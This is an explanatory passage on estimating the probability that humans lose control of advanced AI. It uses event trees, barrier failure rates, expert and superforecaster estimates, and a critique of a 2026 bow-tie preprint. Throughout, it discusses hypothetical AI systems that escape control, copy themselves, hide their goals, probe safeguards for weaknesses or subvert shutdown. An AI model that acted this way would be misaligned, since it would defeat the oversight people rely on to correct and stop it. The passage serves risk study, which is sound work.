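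A safeguard's probability of failure on demand has to include cases where it works too late. Suppose a shutdown switch works 99% of the time, but staff decide to use it before the agent has copied itself elsewhere only 60% of the time. The barrier succeeds with probability 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594, so it fails about 41% of the time. A perfect switch would reduce this only to 40%, so testing the switch alone would miss nearly all of the risk.

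Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think loss of control is more likely to emerge gradually than instantly, which would give people more time to respond. But if the change is gradual, there may be no clear moment to act, and an operator who waits for certainty can use up the extra time.

A barrier can also fail because it is too weak, even if it acts promptly. In 2008 an electrical fault at CERN's Large Hadron Collider released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. According to Sakharov, the flow was well above the worst case in an earlier risk analysis, and CERN then modified its protection measures. For AI the worst case keeps changing, because a system that contained last year's model may have to contain a much more capable one this year.

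### The Swiss cheese model

In the 1990s, the psychologist James Reason popularised the best-known picture of layered safeguards, in which each safeguard is a slice of Swiss cheese and the holes are its weaknesses. A danger that passes through a hole in one slice usually hits the next, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. The holes also open, close and move. Some come from mistakes made on the spot and others from decisions made years earlier, such as a cut to the maintenance budget.

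The Swiss cheese picture is a good argument for having several imperfect safeguards. If holes cover a tenth of each slice and their positions are unrelated, the product rule implies that three slices let through one danger in a thousand. However, the picture does not show why holes might line up. For example, a cut to the maintenance budget can weaken every safeguard at once. Reason recognised that such decisions affect several defences, but people who borrow the picture often leave out these shared causes.

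It also suggests that dangers arrive at random, whereas a capable AI agent could look for the holes. Even unguided attempts are likely to succeed if there are enough of them. If each attempt has an independent one in a thousand chance of getting through, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. An agent that learns from its failures would need fewer attempts to reach the same chance.

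Real safeguards also affect one another. Lundteigen and Rausand caution against crediting many barriers that depend on the same operator, who may have too much to do in an emergency. A new monitor that produces constant false alarms could make staff slower to respond to the old one, so adding one barrier may weaken another. *Engineering a Safer World* treats safety as a property of the whole system and argues that disasters never have a single root cause, a view that is hard to represent as a row of slices in the Swiss cheese model.

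### An event tree after loss of control

The barriers to the right of the top event need an event tree. The example below uses invented probabilities. It starts when an AI system escapes control, and loss of control here includes reversible cases. Detection means people notice while they can still cut the system off from other computers, and isolation means they do so. Recovery means they regain control after the system has spread.

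```
AI system escapes control
├── Detected (0.7)
│   ├── Isolated (0.6)                  0.42
│   └── Not isolated (0.4)
│       ├── Control recovered (0.5)     0.14
│       └── Lasting loss (0.5)          0.14
└── Not detected in time (0.3)
    ├── Control recovered (0.2)         0.06
    └── Lasting loss (0.8)              0.24
```

Each figure on the right is the product of the probabilities along its path, as in the office fire example. Two paths end in lasting loss of control, so the probability of that outcome given an escape is 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.38.

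The lower half has no branch for isolation, because people cannot isolate a system they have not noticed. Yildiz, Constapel and colleagues (2023) left out branches in the same way in *Quantitative Risk Assessment of a Periodically Unattended Bridge*, a study of a cargo ship that can navigate for up to eight hours with nobody on the bridge. They did not split a path at an event that made no difference to the rest of it.

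### Outcomes that cannot overlap

The outcomes of an event tree must be mutually exclusive, meaning that no two can happen in the same case, and their probabilities must sum to 1. The five outcomes here satisfy both rules.

Someone summarising the tree could easily report overlapping outcomes, for example that the escape is detected with probability 0.70, that people recover control with probability 0.20, and that the loss is lasting with probability 0.38. Each figure is correct, but they add up to 1.28 because some detected escapes also count as recoveries or lasting losses. The six consequences in the 2026 estimate overlap in a similar way.

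If every split has the form p and 1 − p, the outcome probabilities will sum to 1 even if the analyst has chosen the outcomes badly, so a correct sum does not prove that the tree is complete. For example, people might shut down most copies of the system while a few survive on computers nobody can find. The tree has to count this as either recovery or lasting loss, and the probabilities depend on which. An analyst who does not decide in advance may use one meaning to estimate the 0.5 and the other to estimate the 0.2.

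### Probabilities that depend on the path

In the tree, recovery has a probability of 0.5 after detection and 0.2 without it, because a system that has spread unnoticed has had longer to establish itself. Using 0.5 on both branches would lower the probability of lasting loss from 0.38 to 0.29.

Using the average recovery rate on both paths would be a less obvious mistake. The probability of reaching the recovery stage is 0.58, and the probability of reaching it and then recovering control is 0.20, so the average rate is about 34%. Using this rate gives the correct total of 0.38 for lasting loss, but it understates the benefit of better detection because it ignores how detection helps later recovery. Raising detection from 0.7 to 0.9 reduces lasting loss to 0.26 in the original tree, but only to 0.30 with the average.

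The tree can also show where improvements would have little effect. Perfect isolation would still leave a 24% chance of lasting loss, all of it from escapes that nobody detected in time.

A split can have more than two branches, which helps when timing matters. Suppose the 0.7 probability of detection consists of 0.4 for detection within an hour and 0.3 for detection after an hour but within a week, and that isolation succeeds 90% of the time after early detection but only 20% of the time after late detection. The probability of isolation is then (0.4 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.42, as before, because the original 0.6 was a weighted average of the 0.9 and 0.2 success rates. If every detection came within the hour, lasting loss would fall from 0.38 to about 0.28, even though people would detect no more escapes.

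### Changing the order

An analyst could draw the same tree with isolation first. The five outcomes would keep their probabilities, but the analyst would need different figures to calculate them. The first split would use the overall probability of isolation, 0.42. The next would use the probability that people had detected the escape, given whether isolation occurred. That probability is 1 if isolation occurred and 0.28 ÷ 0.58 = 0.48 if it did not.

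Few experts could directly estimate the 0.48, which is the probability that somebody had noticed an escape, given that nobody isolated the system. The original order requires an estimate of how often people isolate a system once they have noticed its escape, which a developer could investigate with drills. For this reason, analysts usually put events in the order they happen.

Moving the branches without changing the figures gives a wrong answer. If isolation comes first and its probability stays at 0.6, the probability of lasting loss becomes 0.4 × (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.24, below the correct 0.38. The 0.6 applies only to escapes that people have detected, but the new tree applies it to all escapes. The calculation would be correct for a different safeguard, such as an automatic cut-off that isolates 60% of escaping systems whether or not anyone has noticed them.

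## Assigning probabilities to causes and barriers

Without accident statistics, an analyst has to take the probabilities for a loss of control fault tree from tests on AI models, experts, forecasters with good track records, or researchers' published opinions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) points out that few data yet link actual harm to AI systems. Biological weapons are a partial exception, because the lack of attacks in recent years at least sets an upper limit on how often they occur.

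### Test results

Tests are useful because other people can repeat them, and they suit barriers better than causes. Suppose a monitor catches all 1,000 forbidden actions that its developer has planted. If it missed a fraction p of such actions, the chance of no misses in 1,000 independent trials would be (1 − p)^1000, which drops below 5% once p is above about 0.3%. The test therefore supports an upper limit of about 0.3% on the failure probability, rather than zero. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so 30 trials without a failure would support a limit of about 10%.

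This limit does not apply to an agent that is trying to get past the monitor. Test results give even less direct evidence about the probabilities of causes. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, measure what a model can do. A high score on hacking tasks does not give the probability that the model will hack its own developer, so someone has to estimate that probability by judgement.

### Experts, forecasters and published opinion

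Nuclear engineers have long questioned experts in a structured way to estimate the probability of events that lack statistics. In one version, the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), each expert first answers alone, giving a best guess and a range. The group then discusses why the answers differ, each expert answers again, and the organiser combines the results. Answering alone makes it harder for a senior colleague to sway everyone, and the discussion reveals who has misread the question.

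The result can depend heavily on how the organiser combines the experts' answers. If one expert says 1% and another says 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%. Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds, here 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, which gives a probability of about 9%. When experts disagree this much, it is better to run the calculation separately with each expert's figures and show the spread of results.

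AI experts may understand the subject well without being well calibrated. A person is well calibrated if things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts among the obstacles to modelling AI risk. Superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting competitions, have a measured record. It comes mostly from questions that were settled within a few years, so it is weaker evidence of how accurate their forecasts for 2070 will be.

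Published opinions are the easiest source of probabilities to collect but the weakest, because people who give a figure in an interview have often not defined the event, and the analyst cannot ask them what they assumed.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070 from a chain of six premises. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so we can multiply them using the AND rule.

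In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to estimate probabilities for the same premises. Carlsmith published their figures in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table gives both sets of estimates, with the running product in brackets.

| Premise, given the ones before it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand power, at a feasible cost | 65% (65%) | 80% (80%) |
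| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% (52%) | 90% (72%) |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% (21%) | 58% (42%) |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% (13.5%) | 25% (10.4%) |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% (5.4%) | 5% (0.5%) |
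| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% (5.1%) | 40% (0.2%) |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Modest increases in the first five probabilities, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, would produce a change of that size.

The two columns give nearly the same probability of a trillion dollars of damage. Their probabilities that the damage would grow into a permanent loss of power, which depends on the barriers, differ by a factor of eight. The last premise differs from the others because no future observation would settle whether losing power is a catastrophe if people go on living well.

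Which line of the table to use depends on the definition of loss of control. If the definition only requires an AI system that costs more than $10 billion to stop, as suggested earlier, the fourth line is the closest, and Carlsmith's probability is 13.5%. If it requires permanent loss of power, the probability is 5.4%. The final 5.1% is not an estimate of loss of control.

Other reviewers reached very different totals. One assigned probabilities of 55%, 80%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 80%, which multiply to 3.5%. Another used a chain of only three steps, at 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

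### Why the superforecasters' total was 1%

The superforecasters' figures multiply to 0.2%, but their overall probability for the argument was 1%. Part of the gap may arise because each figure is the median of the group's answers, and the product of medians need not equal the median of the products. Suppose three people judge two premises. One says 90% and 20%, the second says 20% and 90%, and the third says 20% for both. The median for each premise is 20%, which gives a product of 4%, but two of the three people's answers multiply to 18%, so the median of the products is 18%.

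An analyst should multiply each person's figures first and then combine the products, because taking the median for each box of a fault tree and multiplying the medians may produce a result that nobody believes.

The results barely changed Carlsmith's view. Carlsmith found the superforecasters' written arguments unpersuasive and doubted their record on such distant questions, but treated their lower figures as some evidence that this view was too pessimistic. The superforecasters also gave a 6% probability of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 if human-level general AI arrives by 2070. This doesn't contradict the 1%, because the two estimates cover different periods and assume different conditions.

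### Do long chains make the estimate too low?

Some critics argue that breaking a risk into many steps tends to make the estimated total probability too low, an error they call the multiple stage fallacy.

People may avoid probabilities close to 100%. Someone who thinks each of six steps is 97% likely, but writes 85% because it sounds more modest, gets a combined probability of 38% instead of 83%.

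People estimating these probabilities may also forget to condition each step on the earlier ones. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is hard to control. If it is hard, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% probability, and if it is easy, each has 10%. Each step then has an overall probability of 50%, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct figures to multiply are 50%, 82% and 89%, which give 36.5%. The second and third figures are higher because, if the earlier steps have happened, AI is probably hard to control, which makes the later steps more likely.

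Finally, the conclusion can be true when a premise is false. For example, developers might carelessly deploy a dangerous system even if a safe one would have been no harder to build. A chain like Carlsmith's is a single AND gate, so it covers only one route to disaster.

One reviewer objected that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right. If a good outcome needs five conditions that each have a 90% chance, the probability of a bad outcome is 41%. This framing can exaggerate the risk in the same way that Carlsmith's can understate it, because setting each of the five probabilities slightly too low makes the estimated risk too high.

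In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, an online discussion of the report, Carlsmith replies that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things it requires. He had also added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, and in terms of avoiding catastrophe as well as suffering it. Carlsmith is right that giving up decomposition would not solve the problem, but shortening the argument does not add the missing routes, which require more branches.

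### Do details make it too high?

Detail can also push an estimate up, because a specific story is easier to imagine. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and another group for the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave a higher probability, even though an invasion is only one of the ways a break could come about.

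Assigning a probability to every step in a chain gives some protection against this, because the analyst has to multiply by another probability for each added detail. The protection is weaker under an OR gate, as the car experiment showed. Splitting a cause into necessary steps tends to lower an estimate, but splitting it into alternatives tends to raise it.

A sensible check is to estimate the total probability directly before multiplying the steps, then compare the two results. The survey for Carlsmith's superforecasters included such a question. If someone's figures multiply to 1% but their direct estimate was 10%, reviewing the steps may show which figure they do not really believe.

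### SaferAI's method

Murray and colleagues work mostly at SaferAI, a nonprofit organisation that studies AI risk management. Their method, which is the most developed way of turning test results into probabilities for AI risks, has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. For cyberattacks, the researchers combine types of attacker, target and method, and select the combinations that matter most.
2. Break each scenario into a number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the steps an attack needs, and the damage from a successful attack.
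3. Estimate all of these for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators that people can measure, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from the experts' ranges.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 groups each attempt 10 attacks a year. An attack has three steps, which without AI have success probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so 2% of attempts succeed. That makes four successful attacks a year, and at $5 million each the expected damage is $20 million. The experts judge that an AI model able to solve the harder benchmark tasks would raise the second probability to 0.6 and the third to 0.2. Then 6% of attempts would succeed, and the expected damage would rise to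 $60 million. The simulation replaces these single figures with ranges, so it gives results such as "a 10% chance of more than $200 million in damage".

SaferAI has built nine models of this kind, all of cyberattacks. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates in two rounds, and superforecasters led a discussion between them. The questions used two benchmarks, one of hacking puzzles and one of real software flaws. Some experts objected that a benchmark task had little to do with the step they were estimating. SaferAI's researchers accept that this is probably the main limitation at present. Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as estimators, after comparing their answers with those of human experts, because few people know both AI and the relevant field.

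### From cyberattacks to loss of control

Murray and colleagues intend the method to cover loss of control, but several parts would have to change. There may be no human attacker, so the first two quantities would become the number of AI systems with an opportunity to escape and how often one of them tries. The third step does not help, because the risk without AI is zero and experts therefore have no known rate to start from and adjust, as they would for attacks in cybersecurity.

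The indicators would also have to measure a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities. A benchmark can show that a model can copy itself to another computer, but the tree also needs the probability that it would do so against its developer's wishes. Tests of that tendency exist, but the model may recognise them and behave differently. Finally, the output should be the probability of a permanent loss of control by a certain date, because such a loss can happen only once. Expected damage per year is better suited to repeated attacks.

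The method also excludes risks that build up through diffuse effects over time, so it would not cover a gradual loss of control. SaferAI's researchers have since said they are taking a very different and more qualitative approach to loss of control. Their success with cyberattacks is therefore not much evidence that the same calculation would work for loss of control.

### Narrow questions or the total?

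When SaferAI's researchers presented the cyberattack models on an online forum, a critic suggested they would get better estimates by showing experts the AI model and asking them directly for the annual damage. Multiplying the inputs leaves out effects that could completely change the answer. For instance, a profitable attack attracts more attackers, and heavy losses make defenders spend more on security. An expert estimating the total can account for these effects, but the models treat all their inputs as independent.

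The researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. The critic objected that if experts accept every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree with how the organisers combined the steps, and the calculation hides this. The researchers answered that people asked for a total may each imagine a different scenario, so their disagreement could come from the question's ambiguity.

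The researchers also cited three studies from 1988 to 1996 in which more detailed questions led to better estimates. They acknowledged that the studies are old and might not apply to AI. Neither side had a direct comparison for AI risks, and SaferAI had not run one because experts' time is expensive. The researchers could add dependencies to the models, but the experts would then have to estimate how strong those dependencies are.

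The critic's point is stronger for loss of control, because nobody knows whether the list of steps is right. But a developer cannot decide from a total alone whether to spend money on monitoring or on shutdown. It makes sense to ask for estimates of both the steps and the total, using the steps to compare barriers and the total to check the result.

### What people were saying in autumn 2026

In a post on 9 September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the probability that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10%. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, reported the figure as Hubinger gave it. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, quoted the post, but the headline omitted "over" and the introduction added the condition "without proper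 safeguards". An analyst who relied on that summary would have copied a condition that Hubinger did not state.

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, estimated a roughly 50% chance that everyone will die because of AI smarter than humans. Irving did not claim the figure was precise and used it to show that basic disagreements are unresolved. According to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026), Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, put the risk of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three and said it depends on "what we do next".

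Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, talks about AI takeover rather than extinction. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and nobody can stop them any more than one person could stop the US military. Christiano gave a further estimate in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

| Who and when | Event | Period | Condition | Probability |
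|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 9 September | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None stated | Over 10% |
| Irving, 3 October | Everyone dies because of AI | None stated | None stated | About 50% |
| Turner, 23 October | AI kills humanity | 10 years | Depends on what people do next | 1 in 3 |
| Christiano, 9 November | AI takeover | 3 years | Development continues as fast as possible | About 50% |
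| Christiano, 16 November | AI takeover | 1 year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |

Christiano's two figures are consistent. A 50% risk over three years would be about 21% a year at a constant rate, but Christiano expects much of the three-year risk to come after the first year. Christiano also said in the interview that the one-year risk would be significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

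At constant rates, Hubinger's 10% is about 1% a year and Turner's figure is about 4%. The estimates vary widely, but they don't represent expert opinion as a whole, because all four people work on AI safety and someone who thinks the risk is negligible has little reason to announce a number. The table also leaves out people like the mathematician Gowers, who has studied the arguments and is too uncertain to defend any position. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), Gowers notes that 30% within five years is not extreme "in some circles".

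### Keeping totals out of the branches

Each figure in the table is someone's estimate of the probability of a whole catastrophe, after allowing for the chance that safeguards work, so none is the probability of a basic event. Suppose an analyst takes Turner's one in three as the probability that an AI system tries to escape, then multiplies it by a 50% chance that monitoring fails and a 50% chance that shutdown fails. The result is about 8%, but this calculation counts the safeguards twice. It also treats human extinction as a cause of loss of control, when it would be a consequence.

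Using the same estimate of total risk in several branches inflates the result. If a tree has six threats under an OR gate and the analyst assigns Hubinger's total of 10% to each, the combined probability is 47%, assuming the threats are independent.

A published total probability is more useful for comparison with the finished tree. If the tree's safeguards all fail in a quarter of the cases where the cause occurs, the probability of disaster by that route can't exceed 25%. Anyone who puts the total at one in three must therefore expect the safeguards to fail more often or be including a route that the tree leaves out.

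## Calculating the probability, with a 2026 estimate worked through

The 12.8% estimate comes from a preprint posted on 10 June 2026. The researchers drew a bow-tie diagram for the "loss of human control over advanced AI with autonomous strategic agency" by 2070. They took probabilities from published work on AI risk and ran the calculation 1,000 times in a spreadsheet. They set no minimum duration or cost for the top event, and they put emergency shutdown on the right-hand side of the diagram, after the top event, so reversible cases seem to count.

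The paper behind the 2026 estimate lists its probabilities and ranges, so anyone with a calculator can check most of the work. The central figure follows from the inputs, but the margin of error is much too small, and the calculation of the consequences is wrong.

### Six threats and their barriers

The left half of the bow-tie has six threats, each with two or three preventive barriers. The table lists the central value for each input.

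| Threat | Probability of threat | Barriers and how often each fails | Probability of path |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rapidly improves itself | 15% | Containment 60%, computing limits 40%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.62% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 18% | Red-team testing 50%, international governance 55%, computing limits 40% | 1.98% |
| AI hides its real goals (deceptive alignment) | 20% | Corrigibility training 60%, monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 2.70% |
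| AI's values become impossible to correct | 12% | Oversight protocols 55%, monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.49% |
| AI subverts its shutdown mechanisms | 14% | Hardware failsafe 65%, redundant kill switches 60%, computing limits 40% | 2.18% |
| People use aligned AI as a weapon | 10% | Access control 45%, international governance 55% | 2.48% |

Alignment techniques aim to give AI systems the goals people intended, and corrigibility training teaches a system to accept correction. The last column multiplies each threat's probability by the failure probabilities of its barriers. For the first threat, 0.15 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.0162.

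The probabilities of the six paths add up to 12.4%. The reported mean and median are slightly higher, both 12.8%, because some of the input ranges are lopsided. For example, the probability of deceptive alignment ranges from 15% to 30% around a central value of 20%, so its mean is 21.7%. Using the means of all the inputs brings the total to 12.9%, close to the reported figure.

Adding the paths' probabilities is correct only if no two paths can happen together. The researchers state this assumption, but it is hard to believe, since an AI system that hides its goals could also seek power. It also conflicts with their own ranges, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive events cannot add up to more than 100%, and the upper ends of the six ranges add up to 128%. If values were drawn at random from the ranges, the total would exceed 100% in roughly one run in eleven.

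The mistake makes little difference here, since treating the paths as independent and combining them with the OR rule gives 11.8% instead of 12.4%. If the threats tend to occur together, the total would be a little lower still. The assumption that the barriers within each path fail independently matters much more, because barriers that fail together would raise the estimate.

### One run of the simulation

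For the Monte Carlo simulation, the researchers gave every input a triangular distribution, in which the probability rises in a straight line from the lowest value to the most likely one, then falls in a straight line to the highest. For containment, these three values are 50%, 60% and 70%.

In each run, the spreadsheet picks a random number u between 0 and 1 for every input and converts it into a value from the input's range. If the lowest, most likely and highest values are a, c and b, and u is smaller than (c − a)/(b − a), the value is:

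x = a + √(u(b − a)(c − a))

If u is 0.2 for containment, the formula gives 0.5 + √(0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1), or about 56.3%. A mirror-image formula covers larger values of u.

Suppose the same run produces 16.1% for the threat of rapid self-improvement, 45.5% for the failure of computing limits and 43.9% for the failure of alignment techniques. The path then has a probability of 0.161 × 0.563 × 0.455 × 0.439 = 1.8%. The spreadsheet calculates the other five paths the same way, adds the six probabilities and records the total. Over 1,000 runs, the middle 90% of these totals lie between 11.3% and 14.4%.

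Each run's total is a probability of losing control, and nearly every total is close to 12.8%. The researchers obscure this when they write that the barriers avoid loss of control in about 87% of simulations, which suggests that each run simulates a future in which humans either keep or lose control.

Running the simulation more times would make its average more precise but would not correct errors in its inputs. The standard error of the mean, which measures the error from using a limited number of runs, is the standard deviation of the totals divided by the square root of the number of runs. With 1,000 runs, it is already less than 0.04 percentage points.

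### Why the interval is so narrow

An interval from 11.3% to 14.4% is very narrow for an event that has never happened and whose causes are disputed. The researchers contrast it with a range of 10% to 80% from an earlier report on superintelligent systems, and they take its narrowness as a sign of consistency and robustness under their assumptions.

Most of the narrowness comes from drawing every input independently. In the run above, two of the four inputs were above their central values and two were below, so the errors largely cancelled and the path came to 1.8%, close to its central value of 1.6%. The whole left side has 23 inputs. The chance that all of them land in the upper half of their distributions in the same run is one in 2²³, or about one in 8 million, so a simulation with 1,000 runs almost never includes one in which the researchers were too optimistic about every input.

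The probability is 4.3% with every input at its lowest value and 30.1% with every input at its highest. Both results are far outside the reported interval, although the researchers considered all of these input values possible.

The inputs should be correlated, because much of the uncertainty about them has the same source. Someone who thinks AI will be easy to control is likely to give low probabilities to deception, monitoring failures and AI subverting a shutdown. If that person is wrong about one of these, they are probably wrong about the others too.

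In an online survey, 42 people estimated the probability of each step in a chain like Carlsmith's, though some skipped questions. Multiplying answers taken at random from different people gave an average risk of 9.6%, but multiplying each person's own answers gave about 17.3%. The skipped questions account for part of the gap. Mixing the answers also breaks up those of consistent pessimists, whose high probabilities at every step raise the average considerably when multiplied together.

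SaferAI's cyberattack models avoid this problem. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes running the simulation separately on each expert's estimates and then combining the results, so no run mixes an optimist's figures with a pessimist's. The 2026 estimate could not use this method because its figures came from different publications, not from a group of experts who each gave a complete set.

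### What nuclear engineers do about it

Nuclear engineers call this problem the state-of-knowledge correlation (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission). Suppose a power station has two valves of the same type, and engineers estimate the failure probability of both from the same records. If the records make the valves look more reliable than they are, both estimates will be too low.

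The remedy is to group all the events that rely on the same data. In each run, the simulation draws one value and uses it for every event in the group, so the valves are either both fairly reliable or both fairly unreliable.

This changes the average result as well as the spread. If X is the uncertain failure probability of each valve, the probability that both fail is X², and its average is:

E(X²) = E(X)² + Var(X)

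E means the average, and Var is the variance, a measure of how uncertain X is. Drawing the two values separately leaves out the second term. In an example from Drouin and colleagues, the average failure probability of a valve is 0.0015, and multiplying that average by itself gives about 2.3 in a million. The correct answer is 6 in a million, 2.7 times as high. Separate draws also understate the variance of the result by a factor of about 50. In the earlier example, multiplying averages gave too low an answer for the same reason, since three steps all depended on whether AI is hard to control.

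The valves might still fail for unrelated reasons. This correlation is in what people know about the failure rates, whereas in a common-cause failure one cause defeats several barriers at once. Drouin and colleagues caution that accounting for one of these effects does not account for the other.

The nuclear rule clearly applies to the repeated barriers in the 2026 estimate. Its 17 preventive barriers include only 11 different ones, because several appear on more than one path. Limits on computing power appear three times, with the same range each time. If the simulation draws a separate value for each, as the researchers' description implies, a single run can use a failure rate of 31% against self-improving AI and 49% against power-seeking AI. The real failure rates might differ between threats, but the researchers took all three ranges from the same sources and gave them the same notes,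 so any error in one is probably in all three.

The table shows how the interval changes with different assumptions about the draws. The median stays close to 12.8% in every row.

| How the inputs vary | Middle 90% of results |
|---|---|
| Reported in the preprint | 11.3% to 14.4% |
| Every input separately, recalculated | 11.1% to 14.8% |
| One draw for each repeated barrier | 10.7% to 15.2% |
| All inputs rise and fall together | 6.4% to 23.5% |

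The reported interval is slightly narrower than the published ranges imply, even with independent draws. The last row is an extreme case because nobody is equally optimistic about everything. A realistic answer probably lies between the last two rows. Perfect correlation would also raise the mean to about 13.6%, for the same reason as in the valve example.

Even the widest interval reflects only uncertainty about the numbers in this diagram, which Drouin and colleagues call parameter uncertainty. A Monte Carlo simulation like this one does not measure what they call model uncertainty, about whether the diagram has the right structure, or completeness uncertainty, about what it leaves out.

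### Changing one group of inputs at a time

Sensitivity analysis tests which inputs matter most by changing some and holding the rest fixed. The researchers moved five groups of inputs to the low and high ends of their ranges. Moving the six threat probabilities together had the largest effect, giving estimates from 8.2% to 17.9%, a range that extends well outside the reported 90% interval. Alignment techniques had the second-largest effect, with estimates from 11.5% to 14.1%, and the other three groups had smaller effects.

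The next table repeats the exercise using the mean of every other input, and adds two groups that the researchers did not test.

| Inputs changed | All at low end | All at high end |
|---|---|---|
| Six threat probabilities | 8.2% | 18.0% |
| Alignment techniques | 11.5% | 14.3% |
| International governance | 12.1% | 13.7% |
| Shutdown mechanisms | 12.2% | 13.7% |
| Access control | 12.3% | 13.4% |
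| Computing limits (added) | 11.4% | 14.4% |
| All preventive barriers (added) | 6.9% | 21.6% |

The researchers concluded that the threat probabilities have the most influence. But they changed the probabilities of all six threats at once and of only one to three barriers at a time. When all the barrier probabilities change at once, they have more influence than the threat probabilities, so the conclusion depends on which probabilities the researchers changed together.

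They also left out computing limits, which in the same model have a bigger effect than any of the individual barriers they tested. A policymaker who used the published ranking to decide where to spend money would therefore put alignment techniques first.

Even the corrected ranking is weak evidence about which barriers to improve, because a barrier's calculated effect depends on the width of its range. Every range extends ten percentage points on either side of the central value. Ten points is a quarter of the central value for computing limits (40%), but less than a sixth of the central value for the hardware failsafe (65%). If the true uncertainty about the failsafe is much larger, the ranking could change. The analysis also doesn't account for how hard each barrier is to improve, and a ten-point improvement might be easy for one barrier and impossible for another.

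### Six consequences that add up to 162%

The right half of the bow-tie has six consequences, with two or three mitigative barriers each. For each consequence, the researchers multiply the barriers' failure probabilities to get its probability after loss of control, and they rate its severity from 1 to 10. The last column below is the probability multiplied by the severity rating.

| Consequence | Probability after loss of control | Severity | Product |
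|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure collapse | 22.5% | 8 | 1.80 |
| Social and economic breakdown | 27.5% | 7 | 1.93 |
| Resource shortages | 22.5% | 8 | 1.80 |
| Permanent lock-in of non-human values | 39.0% | 9 | 3.51 |
| Human marginalisation, disempowerment or extinction | 22.8% | 10 | 2.28 |
| Cascading global failures | 27.5% | 10 | 2.75 |
| Total | 161.8% | | 14.06 |

The preprint calls this an event tree, but the probabilities of an event tree's outcomes must add up to 100%. These add up to 162% because the consequences overlap. For instance, an infrastructure collapse could cause both an economic breakdown and resource shortages. The table also has no row for the case where none of the six happens.

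The calculation assumes that every consequence follows from loss of control unless a barrier stops it. This is a strong assumption, because an AI system could escape control without threatening the food supply, leaving nothing for the rationing barrier to stop.

An analyst could still treat the six figures as probabilities of consequences that can occur together, and calculate the chance that at least one occurs. If the consequences are independent, that chance is 85%. It could be as low as 39% if the less likely consequences happen only alongside value lock-in, or as high as 100% if the consequences overlap as little as possible. The model therefore implies a substantial chance of at least one of these consequences after a loss of control.

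### A severity score of 1.85

The paper reaches the more reassuring conclusion that mitigation works in most scenarios. It infers this from an "expected severity" of 1.85 out of 10, which it describes as conditional on loss of control.

The score is unconditional because the researchers' formula includes the 12.8% probability of losing control in the probability of each consequence. Without the 12.8%, the severity given loss of control is 14.06. Multiplying 14.06 by 0.128 gives 1.80, close to the reported score. The 14.06 exceeds the scale's maximum of 10 because the formula adds up overlapping consequences as if each were a separate outcome.

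A low score is not evidence of effective mitigation. If every mitigative barrier were useless and loss of control always led to human extinction and nothing else, the score would be 0.128 × 10 = 1.28, which is lower than 1.85. The score is low mainly because the model's probability of loss of control is low.

The preprint also describes the barriers as catching about 75% of the potential harm. In the model, they reduce the sum of the severity ratings by 73%, from 52 to 14. But this reduction only reflects the assumption that each set of barriers fails between about 23% and 39% of the time. The simulation does not test whether an emergency shutdown would work.

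The reported interval for the severity score, from 1.75 to 1.96, also suggests a problem. It extends only about 6% on either side of the median, while the interval for the probability of losing control extends about 12%. If the simulation multiplied that probability by other independently varying quantities, the score should vary by at least as much. The spreadsheet most likely used a fixed probability of losing control when it calculated the severity.

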